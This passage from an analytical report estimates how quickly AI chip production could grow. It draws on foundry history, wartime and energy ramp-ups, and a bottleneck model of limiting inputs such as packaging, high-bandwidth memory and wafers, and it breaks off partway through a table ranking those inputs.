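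Expected equipment spending also fell across the industry when sales of phones and computers weakened in 2022. SEMI's forecast for that year dropped from $109 billion in June to $99 billion in September. In October, SEMI (2022) noted that some shortages had already eased, while the fabs announced by GlobalFoundries, Intel, TSMC and others would not increase production until 2024 or 2025.

TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% in dollar terms in 2023, and the company cut its capital spending by 16%. SEMI estimated that memory makers increased their capacity for DRAM, the main type of working memory, by only 2% that year and did not increase their capacity for flash storage at all.

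New fabs kept opening anyway. SEMI counted 48 due to start operating in 2024, compared with 17 in 2023. Some customers took years to recover, and SEMI (2026) did not report signs of recovery in the industrial and automotive markets until July 2026.

### Caution about AI orders

TSMC is similarly suspicious of its customers' forecasts for AI chips. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he believed each customer was honest, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." Adding up rival companies' forecasts can count the same demand more than once, as with turbine orders during the gas plant boom. TSMC therefore sends its own teams to American data centers to check construction and power supplies, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

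TSMC's spending also looks cautious relative to its revenue. ICLE reports that its capital spending exceeded 50% of revenue in 2021. In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). Its results and guidance imply revenue of about $176 billion, so the budget is about 35% of revenue. Half of revenue would be $88 billion, but TSMC might not be able to use that much, since its finance chief described the supply of equipment as tight.

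But TSMC has become less cautious. It used to stop adding capacity to a process generation once it had reached its target. Now it is building several extra 3-nanometer fabs. 张 reports that nearly 20 TSMC fabs are under construction worldwide. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, although he does not rule out a dip before then. Analysts' forecasts for TSMC's 2027 capital spending average $75 billion and go as high as $90 billion.

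Investment is also rising across the industry. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that spending on 300-millimeter equipment will rise by 31% in 2026, to $149 billion. The outlook for older, 200-millimeter lines is much weaker. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) forecasts that spending on equipment for these lines will rise by 9% in 2026, to $7.6 billion, then fall in each of the next three years, by 37% in total. Wei also said that demand for many older types of chip was weak.

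### Comparing the shortage with AI demand

| Item | Chip foundries, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|
| Starting base | About 24 million wafers a month for the whole chip industry in 2020; chip sales were about 0.5% of world GDP |
| Growth factor | 1.07 for world wafer capacity, 2020–2023; 1.35 for TSMC's capital spending, 2019–2022 |
| Years sustained | Three by TSMC's spending; about three by wafer capacity, at rates only slightly above trend |
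| Who paid | Foundries, mainly from their own revenue, with some customer deposits and government subsidies |
| Limiting input | Existing lines for older chips, then the time needed to build and equip new ones; demand from late 2022 |
| How it ended | Excess stock, lower spending in 2023, and new fabs that opened after the shortage |

This is the historical case closest to AI compute in technology, because the same companies make AI chips, often with the same kinds of machines, and face the same lead times. But it is a weak test of how fast they could expand, because the extreme demand lasted about two years, less time than most new fabs take to build. The factor of 1.07 comes from a period when foundries correctly suspected that demand would fade and had to expand production of many kinds of chips at once.

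The supply of AI chips can also grow faster than total wafer capacity if foundries switch lines from other products to AI chips. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones accounted for 21%. If wafers were divided in the same proportions, switching all smartphone capacity to high-performance computing would increase the supply of those chips by about 31%, but only one time. Further growth would require new fabs, and most of those that TSMC approves in 2026 will not produce wafers before 2028.

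## Comparing the cases with larger samples of technologies

The table compares ten periods of industrial expansion. It lists growth in annual output or additions separately from growth in production capacity or stock, because the two often differ widely.

| Case | Starting base | Main payer | Growth factor, output or additions | Growth factor, capacity or stock | Years sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
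| US aircraft, 1939–1944 | 0.3% of the value of US manufacturing plant | Federal government | 2.4 (weight) | 1.8 (floor space) | 5 |
| Solar modules, 2007–2011 | 4 GW a year | Private companies, with government support | 1.74 | 1.61 (factories) | 4 |
| US gas-fired plants, 1999–2003 | 23% of US generating capacity | Private companies, largely with loans | 1.6 (net gains to 2002) | 1.15 (stock) | 4 |
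| Solar modules, 2020–2023 | 179 GW a year | Private companies, with government support | 1.51 | 1.50 (factories) | 3 |
| US tight oil, 2010–2014 | 0.1% of US GDP | Private companies, partly with loans | 1.5 | 1.27 (oil rigs) | At least 4 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, 2020–2025 | About 270 GWh a year | Private companies, with government support | 1.43 | 1.3 (factories, 2025) | At least 5 |
| US 155 mm shells, 2022–2026 | 14,000 a month | US Army | 1.26 | – | About 2 |
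| US computing and telecom investment, 1995–2000 | Already a large industry | Private companies, largely with loans | 1.24 | – | 5 |
| Cloud data centers, 2010s | 1% of the world's electricity | Technology companies | – | 1.15–1.18 (sites) | Whole decade |
| Chip foundries, 2020–2023 | 24 million wafers a month | Foundries | – | 1.07 (wafer capacity) | 3 |

The median annual growth factor is 1.5 for output and about 1.3 for capacity or stock. The range is wide. Five years at 1.24 triples output, while five years at 2.4 multiplies it by 80.

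Industries that started small generally grew faster. Solar production, for instance, grew more slowly in its second burst, which began from a much larger base. Government funding did not guarantee fast growth. The federal government paid for both the aircraft and the shells, though it spent far more on aircraft relative to the size of the economy.

Fast growth was also brief. Aircraft output by weight at least doubled in each of four years, and no other case in the table doubled its output for that long. Most of the industries that grew by more than 40% a year sustained that rate for three to five years. Ten cases are too few to separate the influences on growth, especially since wartime aircraft production had a small base, a determined buyer and almost unlimited money together.

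### Why famous ramp-ups are a biased sample

People remember wartime aircraft production because it succeeded. Industries that tried to expand and failed leave fewer books and statistics, so a sample of well-known cases has a selection bias and overstates how fast a typical attempt proceeds.

For example, suppose 100 industries try to expand quickly. Half achieve a growth factor above 1.2, and ten exceed 1.55. If the growth factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ten fastest average about 1.7. A reader who knows only those ten would expect about 1.7 from the next attempt, although a result near 1.2 is more likely.

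Industry totals can also hide failures. World battery deployment kept growing rapidly while Northvolt failed, because successful manufacturers supplied the customers instead. The world total is therefore a poor guide to what one new company or country can achieve.

A larger sample reduces this bias but introduces another. Most technologies spread under ordinary demand, with nobody trying to produce as much as possible, so their growth rates understate what an industry could do if its customers were desperate. It is best to use large samples to estimate normal growth and the few emergency cases to estimate how far an industry can exceed it.

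### Growth rates of 112 technologies

*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample. The researchers began with 5,990 national records of how people and firms adopted 130 technologies, from farm equipment to digital devices. They fitted a logistic curve to each record and kept the 1,750 good fits, which cover 112 technologies.

The fitted curve's growth constant *k* is its initial growth rate, so the early growth factor is e^*k*. The median *k* is 0.16, which gives an early growth factor of 1.17. With that *k*, a technology takes 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Its use rises ninefold over that period, so its average growth factor is only 1.08.

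The table converts the growth constants for five categories into early growth factors.

| Category | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technologies | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Energy supply | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Materials | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| Chemicals and industry | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Infrastructure | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.12 |

Newer, smaller, simpler and shorter-lived technologies spread faster. But no combination of the characteristics that Greene and colleagues tested explained more than 32% of the variation, so these characteristics are not enough to estimate a technology's rate of spread precisely.

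The sample includes only technologies that reached the market and left public data, so it too favors successes. It also leaves out any record with a growth constant above 1 (a growth factor above about 2.7), because a fit that fast may be an error. The sample therefore cannot show how rare faster growth is, such as that of American aircraft output by weight in 1941 and 1942.

### Normal growth and emergency growth

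*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) directly compares normal growth with emergency growth to estimate how fast the world could build electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water.

For normal growth, they used wind and solar capacity over every seven-year period from 1995 to 2010. Capacity grew by an average of 39% a year worldwide and 50% in the European Union. These rates are high for normal growth, because wind and solar are the fastest-growing energy technologies in history and those were their fastest years.

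For emergency growth, Odenweller and colleagues chose 11 cases, including American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, nuclear power in France, high-speed rail in China, and smartphones. Growth averaged 126% a year, a factor of 2.26. Only the American wartime cases exceeded 100%, so without them the average would be no higher than that. The researchers left out Covid vaccinations, which grew much faster still, as an outlier.

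The average of 126% is also not comparable with growth in annual output, because the study measured a stock in nearly all the cases, including aircraft. The cumulative total of American military planes built from 1939 onward grew by a factor of 2.6 a year to 1944, while annual production grew by a factor of 2.1. The study also fitted logistic curves to these cases and took the early growth rate, before the ceiling slows growth. Applying 126% to several years of factory output would therefore overestimate how fast it can grow.

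The forecast for hydrogen depended largely on which of the two samples the study used. The European Union wanted 100 gigawatts of electrolyzers by 2030, and the study projected about 0.9 gigawatts in 2023. To reach the target, capacity would have to grow by a factor of about 1.95 each year for seven years. The study estimated the probability of this at 0.2% with normal growth and 49% with emergency growth.

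### Does exponential growth turn linear?

In a 2009 article in *Nature*, Kramer and Haigh, two members of Shell's scenario team, proposed two "laws" of energy growth. A new energy source grows about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. It then grows linearly, adding roughly the same amount of capacity each year.

The climate researcher Glen Peters disputed the second law. According to Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020), Peters argued that older energy sources other than nuclear power were still growing exponentially, but more slowly because they crowded one another out. On this view, the future growth of renewables depends on whether they can replace fossil fuels.

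Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, found evidence that growth slows within countries. They fitted S-curves to wind and solar power and measured the steepest part of each curve. At peak growth, a typical country added onshore wind power equal to 0.8% of its total electricity supply each year, and half of countries fell between 0.6% and 1.1%. The figure for solar was 0.6%, and half of countries fell between 0.4% and 0.9%.

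These percentages are shares of the whole electricity market, not growth rates of wind or solar power. If total supply is constant and a country adds wind power equal to 0.8% of it each year, wind power grows by a factor of 1.4 in a year when its share starts at 2%, but by only 1.1 when it starts at 8%.

The study covered the 60 largest electricity markets. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the highest peaks were in fairly small countries, such as Ireland at 2.6% for wind and Chile at 1.8% for solar. Countries that started later did not grow faster, even though they could buy cheaper and better equipment. Less favorable economic and political conditions probably canceled out that advantage.

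Solar power has since weakened both claims. Its long-run average growth of 35% a year is faster than the 26% in the first law. In 2023 it supplied about 5% of the world's electricity, or roughly 1% of all energy, the level at which growth should turn linear under the second law. Annual installations instead rose another 50% in two years. The fall that SolarPower Europe forecasts for 2026 could be the start of a linear phase or another pause.

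*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2021 study, revises that study's account of national growth. It found that many apparent peaks were temporary. Growth often comes in pulses, typically after a policy change, and in some countries, including China and Australia, it sped up after the first pulse. Worldwide, the paper detected a peak in annual additions for onshore wind but not for solar.

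They also tested how well different methods would have predicted the 2023 shares of world electricity from data up to 2015.

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Model based on many countries | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

The exponential curve was too high because it allowed for no slowdown, and the logistic curve was too low because it treated a temporary slowdown as the approach to a ceiling. The third method used 13,000 simulated worlds, each with 150 countries that adopt a technology at different times, to estimate how growth in the early countries relates to later world growth. It did better than both curves, which is a good reason to combine many histories instead of extending one curve. Its range for solar in 2050 is still wide, from 10% to 47% of world electricity.

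### The choice of analogue in carbon removal

Like AI forecasters, carbon removal researchers must predict the growth of an industry with little history of its own. Direct air capture plants use chemicals to take carbon dioxide out of the air. *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050* (Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues, 2026) applies the growth rates of three older technologies to these plants, starting from an expected capacity of 8.8 million tons a year in 2030.

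| Analogue | Growth factor | Median capacity in 2050 (million tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas | 1.04 | 20 |
| Ammonia production | 1.11 | 70 |
| Wind power | 1.20 | 250 |

Simple compounding over 20 years gives 19 million and 71 million tons for the first two rows, almost the same as the model. For wind it gives 337 million tons, because it ignores the limited demand that slows growth in the model. The choice of analogue therefore matters more than the complicated part of such a forecast.

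The starting base matters almost as much. With ten times the capacity in 2030, the ammonia forecast for 2050 rises from 70 million to about 500 million tons. In *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage*, Edwards, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found an even wider spread between analogues. The direct air capture industry would reach up to 4.9 billion tons by midcentury if it grows like solar power, and as little as 0.2 billion if it grows like gas pipelines.

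The forecast also depends on the period chosen for each analogue. Zurbriggen and colleagues use 20% a year for wind, while Odenweller and colleagues use 39% for wind and solar together in their fastest years. Forecasters should choose the analogues and their dates before calculating, because it is easy to find a precedent for almost any result.

### Why energy may be a poor sample for chips

Most of these studies concern energy because researchers wanted to test climate scenarios. But a new power source usually has to take customers from existing ones in a market that grows slowly. AI chips mostly supply new computing capacity, so they aren't limited in the same way. In Greene and colleagues' sample, technologies that did not replace an older one had a median early growth factor of 1.25, compared with 1.14 for those that did.

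Chips also have much shorter lives than power plants. Short-lived technologies spread faster in the full sample, but not among those bought mainly by firms, and firms are the main buyers of AI chips. The chips' short lives alone are therefore not a good reason to predict rapid growth.

Chip factories are much more complex than wind and solar farms, which makes fast growth harder. In the same sample, complex technologies had a median early growth factor of 1.13, compared with 1.21 for simple ones. Solar power could also grow through thousands of separate projects, so one failed project had little effect on its overall growth.

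Energy technologies are a better sample for data centers and their power supplies than for chips, because these need land, permits and grid connections, just as wind and solar farms do. For chips, an estimator should also look at the foundry record.

### A low, middle and high rate

One can combine the samples into three rates for annual physical output. These rates are scenarios for an industry facing strong demand and do not have exact probabilities.

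| Scenario | Growth factor | Increase after 3 years | Increase after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Middle | 1.4 | 2.7-fold | 5.4-fold |
| High | 2.0 | 8-fold | 32-fold |

The low rate is close to the median of 1.17 for 112 technologies and to the growth in cloud data center sites. It applies if companies expand steadily but take few risks. An industry can grow more slowly, as the foundries did.

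The middle rate is close to 1.39, the worldwide average for wind and solar in their fastest years, and to 1.43, the rate for battery deployment. It is slightly below the median of 1.5 for output in the historical cases, which allows for selection bias. At this rate, many suppliers expand at once and accept some risk of overbuild.

The high rate matches growth in the number of American military planes from 1940 to 1944. The rate of 2.4 for aircraft weight, measured from 1939, would be too high for most purposes because it starts from a smaller base and includes a shift toward heavier planes. A forecaster who uses the high rate should identify who would bear the cost of building too much.

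The high rate should also be limited to four years, because no case in the table doubled its output every year for longer than that. A five-year forecast could double output each year for four years and then apply the middle rate, which gives a 22-fold increase instead of 32-fold. All three rates should be lower for factories, drilling rigs or other production capacity, because output grew faster than capacity in most of the cases.

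## Finding the input that limits a ramp-up

The low, middle and high rates of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0 describe whole industries under different conditions. Choosing among them for AI requires knowing which input is scarcest, how fast its suppliers can expand and which input will run short next.

### Output with fixed proportions

If every unit of a product needs a fixed amount of each input, output equals the smallest of these ratios:

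output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*a*ₙ)

Here *x* is the supply of an input and *a* is the amount that one unit of the product needs. Suppose an AI chip needs two dies, eight stacks of memory, one place on a packaging line and 2.4 kilowatts of new data center power. In year 1, suppliers can provide 4 million dies, 9.6 million memory stacks, 1 million packaging places and 3.6 gigawatts of power. These supplies then grow by 15%, 50%, 60% and 20% a year, respectively. The table shows how many chips, in millions, each supply is enough to make or power.

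| Year | Dies | Memory | Packaging | Power | Output | Growth factor | Limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | – | Packaging |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.6 | Packaging |
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.56 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.35 | Power |
| 4 | 3.04 | 4.05 | 4.10 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 1.2 | Power |

Packaging limits output for two years, and then power does. A forecaster who extended year 2's growth factor of 1.6 would predict 4.1 million chips in year 4, which is 58% too many. The forecast is too high because power has become scarcer than packaging, not because anything went wrong at the packaging plants.

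The date of the change depends on how plentiful the second input is at the start and how much more slowly it grows:

years until the change = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*g*₁/*g*₂)

Here *s* is the number of chips the second input could support divided by the number the limiting input could support, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the growth factors of the limiting and second inputs. Power could initially support 1.5 times as many chips as packaging could, so it becomes the limit after 1.4 years. Eventually the slowest-growing input becomes the limit, however plentiful it was at first. Dies could support twice the output of year 1, but they would be the limit by year 8.

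In year 1, an extra packaging place allows one more chip to be made, but an extra die does not. A company that expects to earn $20,000 from a chip after paying for all the other inputs could therefore pay almost $20,000 for a packaging place that costs $1,000 to provide. The price of a limiting input can thus rise many times over. A sharp price rise is good evidence of a limit, although long-term contracts can hide the limit for a while. Unused stocks of the other inputs are another sign.

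### Ways around a shortage

The proportions are fixed only for a given design and production method. If engineers in the example reduced the power each chip needs from 2.4 kilowatts to 2.0, the power available in year 3 would be enough for 2.59 million chips. Output would then rise by 19%, to the packaging plants' limit of 2.56 million.

Producers can also replace the scarce input with a different one. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off most of America's natural rubber, and by 1945 the United States was using only 14% as much of it as in 1941. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016) describes how synthetic rubber made up the shortfall by 1944. A government committee chose which type to make in September 1942, and a plant making one of its main ingredients was running by May 1943. Chemists had invented the material before the war, so producers only had to scale up production.

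A substitute for a scarce input may be worse than the original. In 1942 American shipyards were short of turbines and gears for fast cargo ships, but had more than enough older steam engines for slow ones. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the engine makers could supply engines for about 75 extra slow ships that year. But a fast ship could carry about as much freight over time as two slow ones, so counting ships would have exaggerated the gain.

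An industry can use stocks of an input to produce more than the current supply of that input would allow, until the stocks run out. While the stocks last, forecasters can overestimate the industry's capacity.

Finally, a government or a rich buyer can take the input from other users. The last American civilian car of the war left the production line on February 10, 1942. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, reports that the car industry had consumed 80% of the country's rubber, 13% of its copper and about 10% of its aluminum. Stopping car production therefore saved a lot of rubber but could increase the aluminum available to everyone else by only about 11%. If an industry already uses a share *s* of an input, taking all the rest can multiply the industry's supply by at most 1/*s*, and only once.

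### Machine tools and aluminum, 1940 to 1943

In 1940 the United States lacked munitions factories and the machines to equip them. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut and shape the metal parts of nearly every other machine. American Machinist recounts that officials understood the need for new plants but generally did not realize that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools. The toolmakers were mostly small family firms with little capital, and a specialized tool could take up to two years to build, according to TIME's *Bottlenecks*.

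Machine tools tend to run short early because rapid growth multiplies orders for them. Suppose an industry has 100 machines and replaces 10 each year. To expand its capacity by half in one year, it has to buy 60, six times the usual number. If it then stops growing, it needs only about 15 a year. A toolmaker that expands to meet the peak may soon have far too much capacity.

Published figures for the growth of machine-tool production vary. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* gives deliveries of $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, which uses the trade association's figures, gives $775 million for 1941 and an expected $1.5 billion for 1942. If toolmakers met that forecast, deliveries grew 7.5-fold from 1939 to 1942, or almost doubled each year. Gropman says production rose "more than six times" during the war, which implies annual growth by a factor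 of at least 1.8 if most of the rise came by 1942.

Some accounts instead claim a 50-fold increase, probably measured from the worst year of the Great Depression. American toolmakers shipped about 50,000 machines in 1929, 5,500 in 1932 and 300,000 in 1942, so shipments rose 55-fold from 1932 but only sixfold from 1929. The sixfold figure is the right one for estimating how fast a working industry can expand.

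Machine tool production peaked in 1942, while aircraft production was still rising fast. Once the new factories were equipped, they needed few additional tools, and materials became the more serious shortage.

Aluminum was the most important material for aircraft. Rockoff reports that production increased 6.9-fold from its 1939 level and more than quadrupled between January 1941 and its peak in 1943. Both figures imply that production grew by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 a year. The government financed the new plants. Steel production rose only 1.8-fold from 1939 to its peak in March 1944, but it started from a far larger base.

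The total weight of airframes produced grew by a factor of 2.7 a year from 1939 to 1943, much faster than aluminum production, so aircraft makers must have received a growing share of the metal. An industry that begins as a small customer can grow faster than its suppliers for several years by taking a larger share of their output. AI chip designers did the same with packaging and memory.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

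In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct the country's war industries. Its planning committee, led by Robert Nathan, soon found that the armed forces had ordered more than the economy could produce. The committee's research chief was Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of the national accounts that economists use to measure GDP. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) shows how Nathan and Kuznets used these new accounts to argue that the first war plans were infeasible.

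They compared the military goals with national income, the labor force and supplies of raw materials. The table gives their estimates for munitions and war construction, in billions of dollars.

| Date of estimate | Year of production | Stated goals | Feasible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1942 | 62.6 | 40 |
| March 1942 | 1943 | 110.1 | 60 |
| September 1942 | 1942 | about 55 | 45–47 |
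| October 1942 | 1943 | 97, including work left over from 1942 | 75 |

The estimates of feasible output rose during the year, perhaps partly because of higher prices, so the early ones may have been too cautious. But the goals exceeded every estimate. The planning committee warned that trying to meet such goals would reduce useful output, because builders would put up factories that had no materials and manufacturers would fill warehouses with parts for weapons they couldn't finish. This was happening by September, when production was well ahead of schedule for some easy items and far behind for many harder ones.

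Kuznets's reasoning is useful for other ramp-ups because it relied mainly on how fast production had recently been rising and how fast it could reasonably rise next, rather than on a single shortage. The committee thought materials were the immediate limit, but an apparent shortage of materials might really be a shortage of parts, caused by problems with factories, workers or organization. Fixing that shortage could then reveal another existing limit.

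By October 1941, shipyards had received enough steel, by weight, for 55 more ships than they had finished by the following April. They still had to wait for steel because the mills had often sent the wrong sizes or sent plates in the wrong order. National totals would have shown plenty of steel. The committee also pointed out that annual figures understate shortages in particular months, since a surplus in December cannot make up for a shortage in June.

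Good estimates of what each product needed were rare. Gropman gives an extreme example: a military planning board estimated that an army of 4 million would need 25,000 tons of copper over the first two years of war, but the true requirement was nearly 1 million tons. With an error that large, the fixed-proportions formula would have given the wrong limiting input.

General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief supply officer, urged the board in October 1942 to reject the economists' findings. He also wanted them suppressed, and a phrase from his memorandum became the title of a book on the dispute, which the Hoover Institution reviewed in *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. The board sided with the economists. It told the military chiefs that the program was impossible and asked them to move part of it into 1944, while protecting the president's priorities, which included aircraft and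 merchant ships.

Even the more realistic estimates could be too high for a particular product. In October 1942, officials expected the plants then under construction to have capacity for about 107,000 planes in 1943, about 25% more than the industry went on to build. They listed engines, propellers, aluminum parts, machine tools, alloy steel and copper as the main limits. A committee on aircraft production still recommended keeping the president's target of 125,000.

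### The Controlled Materials Plan

The government had first tried to manage shortages by giving each contract a priority rating, and factories had to fill higher-rated orders first. But officials had little reason to give their own projects a low rating, and contractors could pass their ratings on to suppliers. So many orders soon had the top rating, A-1, that it was almost meaningless. In November 1941 the government divided A-1 into ten grades, and later added higher ones. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, call this "priorities inflation."

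The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this competition with a budget for steel, copper and aluminum. It worked in several steps:

1. The Army, the Navy and other agencies estimated how much metal their programs needed.
2. The War Production Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed part of their shares to their suppliers, who used them to order metal from the mills.

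An agency with too little steel had to reduce or delay some of its programs. The plan began with seven agencies, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen by that August. The plan covered only three metals, but the board divided them into dozens of categories because copper wire is no use to someone who needs copper sheet.

Under the plan, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, about 27% more than the expected supply. The board allotted 16.9 million, still 10% more than it expected the mills to produce. It may have wanted to keep pressure on the mills. Agencies and contractors also tended to leave part of their allotments unused, partly because they had overstated their needs.

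Many historians have credited the plan with breaking the bottlenecks in war production, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that it came too late. Officials announced it in November 1942, tried it out from April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. By then, munitions production had reached 86% of its wartime peak. Statistical tests show that production growth for most types of munitions sped up around January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, and that total production did not accelerate when the plan began. The tests cannot show whether the plan improved the mix of weapons, and having the right metal can matter more than the total amount. But they make it hard to believe that better allocation caused most of the growth. Earlier investment in factories and materials is a better explanation.

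By 1943 the supply of workers was becoming the tighter limit. In 1939 about 17% of the labor force was unemployed or on government work programs. In 1944 unemployment was 1.2%. The planning committee had calculated in November 1942 that the production schedules would require 4 million workers beyond the normal labor force if the military grew to 7.5 million. The War Production Board, quoted by Gropman, described severe shortages in late 1944 at foundries, tire plants, most aircraft plants and elsewhere.

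The sequence from factories and tools to materials and then labor is a simplification, because different products were short of different things at the same time. Rockoff notes that the armed forces eventually had enough planes but too few pilots, so an estimate of air power based only on aircraft production would have missed the pilot shortage.

### The polysilicon shortage, 2004 to 2008

Solar manufacturers went through a similar shortage in peacetime. For years they had made cells largely from scrap and surplus silicon that chipmakers didn't want. After Germany raised its solar subsidies in 2004, sales jumped and there was no longer enough of this silicon. Solar companies then had to compete with chipmakers for new polysilicon.

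Polysilicon sold for about $30 a kilogram before the shortage. In 2008 the spot price, for immediate delivery, passed $400. A panel needed roughly 10 grams of silicon per watt at the time, so the silicon rose from $0.30 per watt to $4, about the price of a finished panel. Most panel makers stayed in business only because they bought much of their silicon under older or longer contracts at far lower prices.

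High prices could not increase the silicon supply quickly. A polysilicon plant is a large chemical works that has to remove almost all impurities, and a new one typically took two to three years to build. Producers also remembered an earlier glut, so many would expand only after customers signed long contracts and paid deposits, terms that the chip foundry UMC also set in 2021.

Panel makers meanwhile reduced the silicon needed per panel by cutting thinner wafers and wasting less material. The American company First Solar expanded quickly with cadmium telluride panels, which need no polysilicon. These changes helped the industry keep growing, though the shortage raised costs and slowed growth.

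Many new polysilicon plants began to open just as demand weakened. Spain cut its solar subsidies in 2008, and the financial crisis made solar farms harder to finance. The spot price fell below $100 in 2009, and buyers who had signed long contracts near the peak had to pay far more than the market price. Cheap silicon then helped solar production keep growing rapidly until 2011. The shortage had lasted about four years, somewhat longer than it took to build a plant, because producers hesitated before starting construction.

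### Which inputs limited AI chips in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, the processor chips that do the calculations. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

The calculation starts with estimated chip sales. Epoch AI adds an allowance for chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, and then uses die sizes, memory per chip and the share of faulty parts to work out how much of each component the companies consumed. It divides the results by total supply:

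- For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each chip generation by an estimated wafer price, then adjusts for TSMC's market share of about 90%. The total is 3.2–3.5 million wafers.
- For HBM, it uses the memory maker Micron's estimates of the market's value, which give about $31.6 billion.
- For packaging, it uses industry estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which give about 580,000–625,000 wafers.

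TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. For chips shipped in 2025, Epoch AI therefore counts logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain figures and reports the median.

The 90% estimate for packaging is the share of capacity in use, so it shows that the lines were nearly full. For HBM, 90% is a share of sales, and AI chips would account for most HBM sales even if memory makers had idle lines. The HBM estimate shows that chip designers could gain little by outbidding other buyers, but proving a shortage also requires evidence such as rising prices or sold-out production.

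The packaging figures also show how fast a limiting input can grow. The growth factors use the middle of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 |

These rates match or exceed the growth of wartime machine-tool production, although packaging started from a tiny base. Packaging added about 32,500 wafers per month in 2025, compared with 23,000 in 2024, though its growth factor was lower. The HBM market grew at a similar rate, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but part of that may reflect higher prices.

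Logic dies were much less scarce. AI companies used 12% of advanced wafers, so they could in principle increase their supply about eightfold by taking the rest from phones, computers and other products. But if the number of wafers for AI doubled each year while total capacity grew 14% a year, the rate SEMI forecasts for advanced chips, AI's share would be 21% in 2026, 37% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. In 2029 AI would need more wafers than the world could make. The limit would arrive sooner in practice, because other customers would not give up all their chips.

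The 12% average also combines several chip generations, from 5 to 3 nanometers. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use the 3-nanometer generation, so a shortage of 3-nanometer capacity could begin while older lines still had spare capacity. The shipyards had the same problem with steel plates, which were plentiful by weight but not in the sizes the yards needed.

### AI's limiting inputs in 2026

TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometer lines in 2026 suggests that 3-nanometer wafers have become scarce. Its extra fab in Tainan will not relieve the shortage before 2028.

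Memory makers can still convert lines from ordinary computer and phone memory to HBM. In December 2025 Micron announced it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers. By Micron's estimate, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so converting too many lines would create a shortage of ordinary memory, which AI servers also need. Further growth therefore depends on new memory fabs.

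Both kinds of fab need lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns. TSMC says chipmaking equipment is already in tight supply. ASML is in much the same position as the wartime toolmakers. If advanced capacity is growing by 14% a year, raising that to 28% would take about twice as many new machines each year. Orders would then fall by half if growth returned to 14%.

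A shortage of skilled workers can also delay a fab's opening, as TSMC found in Arizona. Companies can train more equipment installers or bring them from abroad, so this is mainly a local limit. It is most serious when a company builds far from its existing fabs.

Power equipment is harder to rank because the shortage varies from site to site. Developers with early turbine reservations or good grid connections can keep building while others wait years for turbines. Power will become a tighter limit as developers use up the best sites.

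The table ranks the four inputs by how likely each is to limit how many AI chips enter service in 2027 and 2028. The order is a judgment, and the first three are close in likelihood.

| Rank | Input | Reason | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-bandwidth memory | AI already buys nearly all of it, and converting other memory lines is costly | About two years or more for a new fab |
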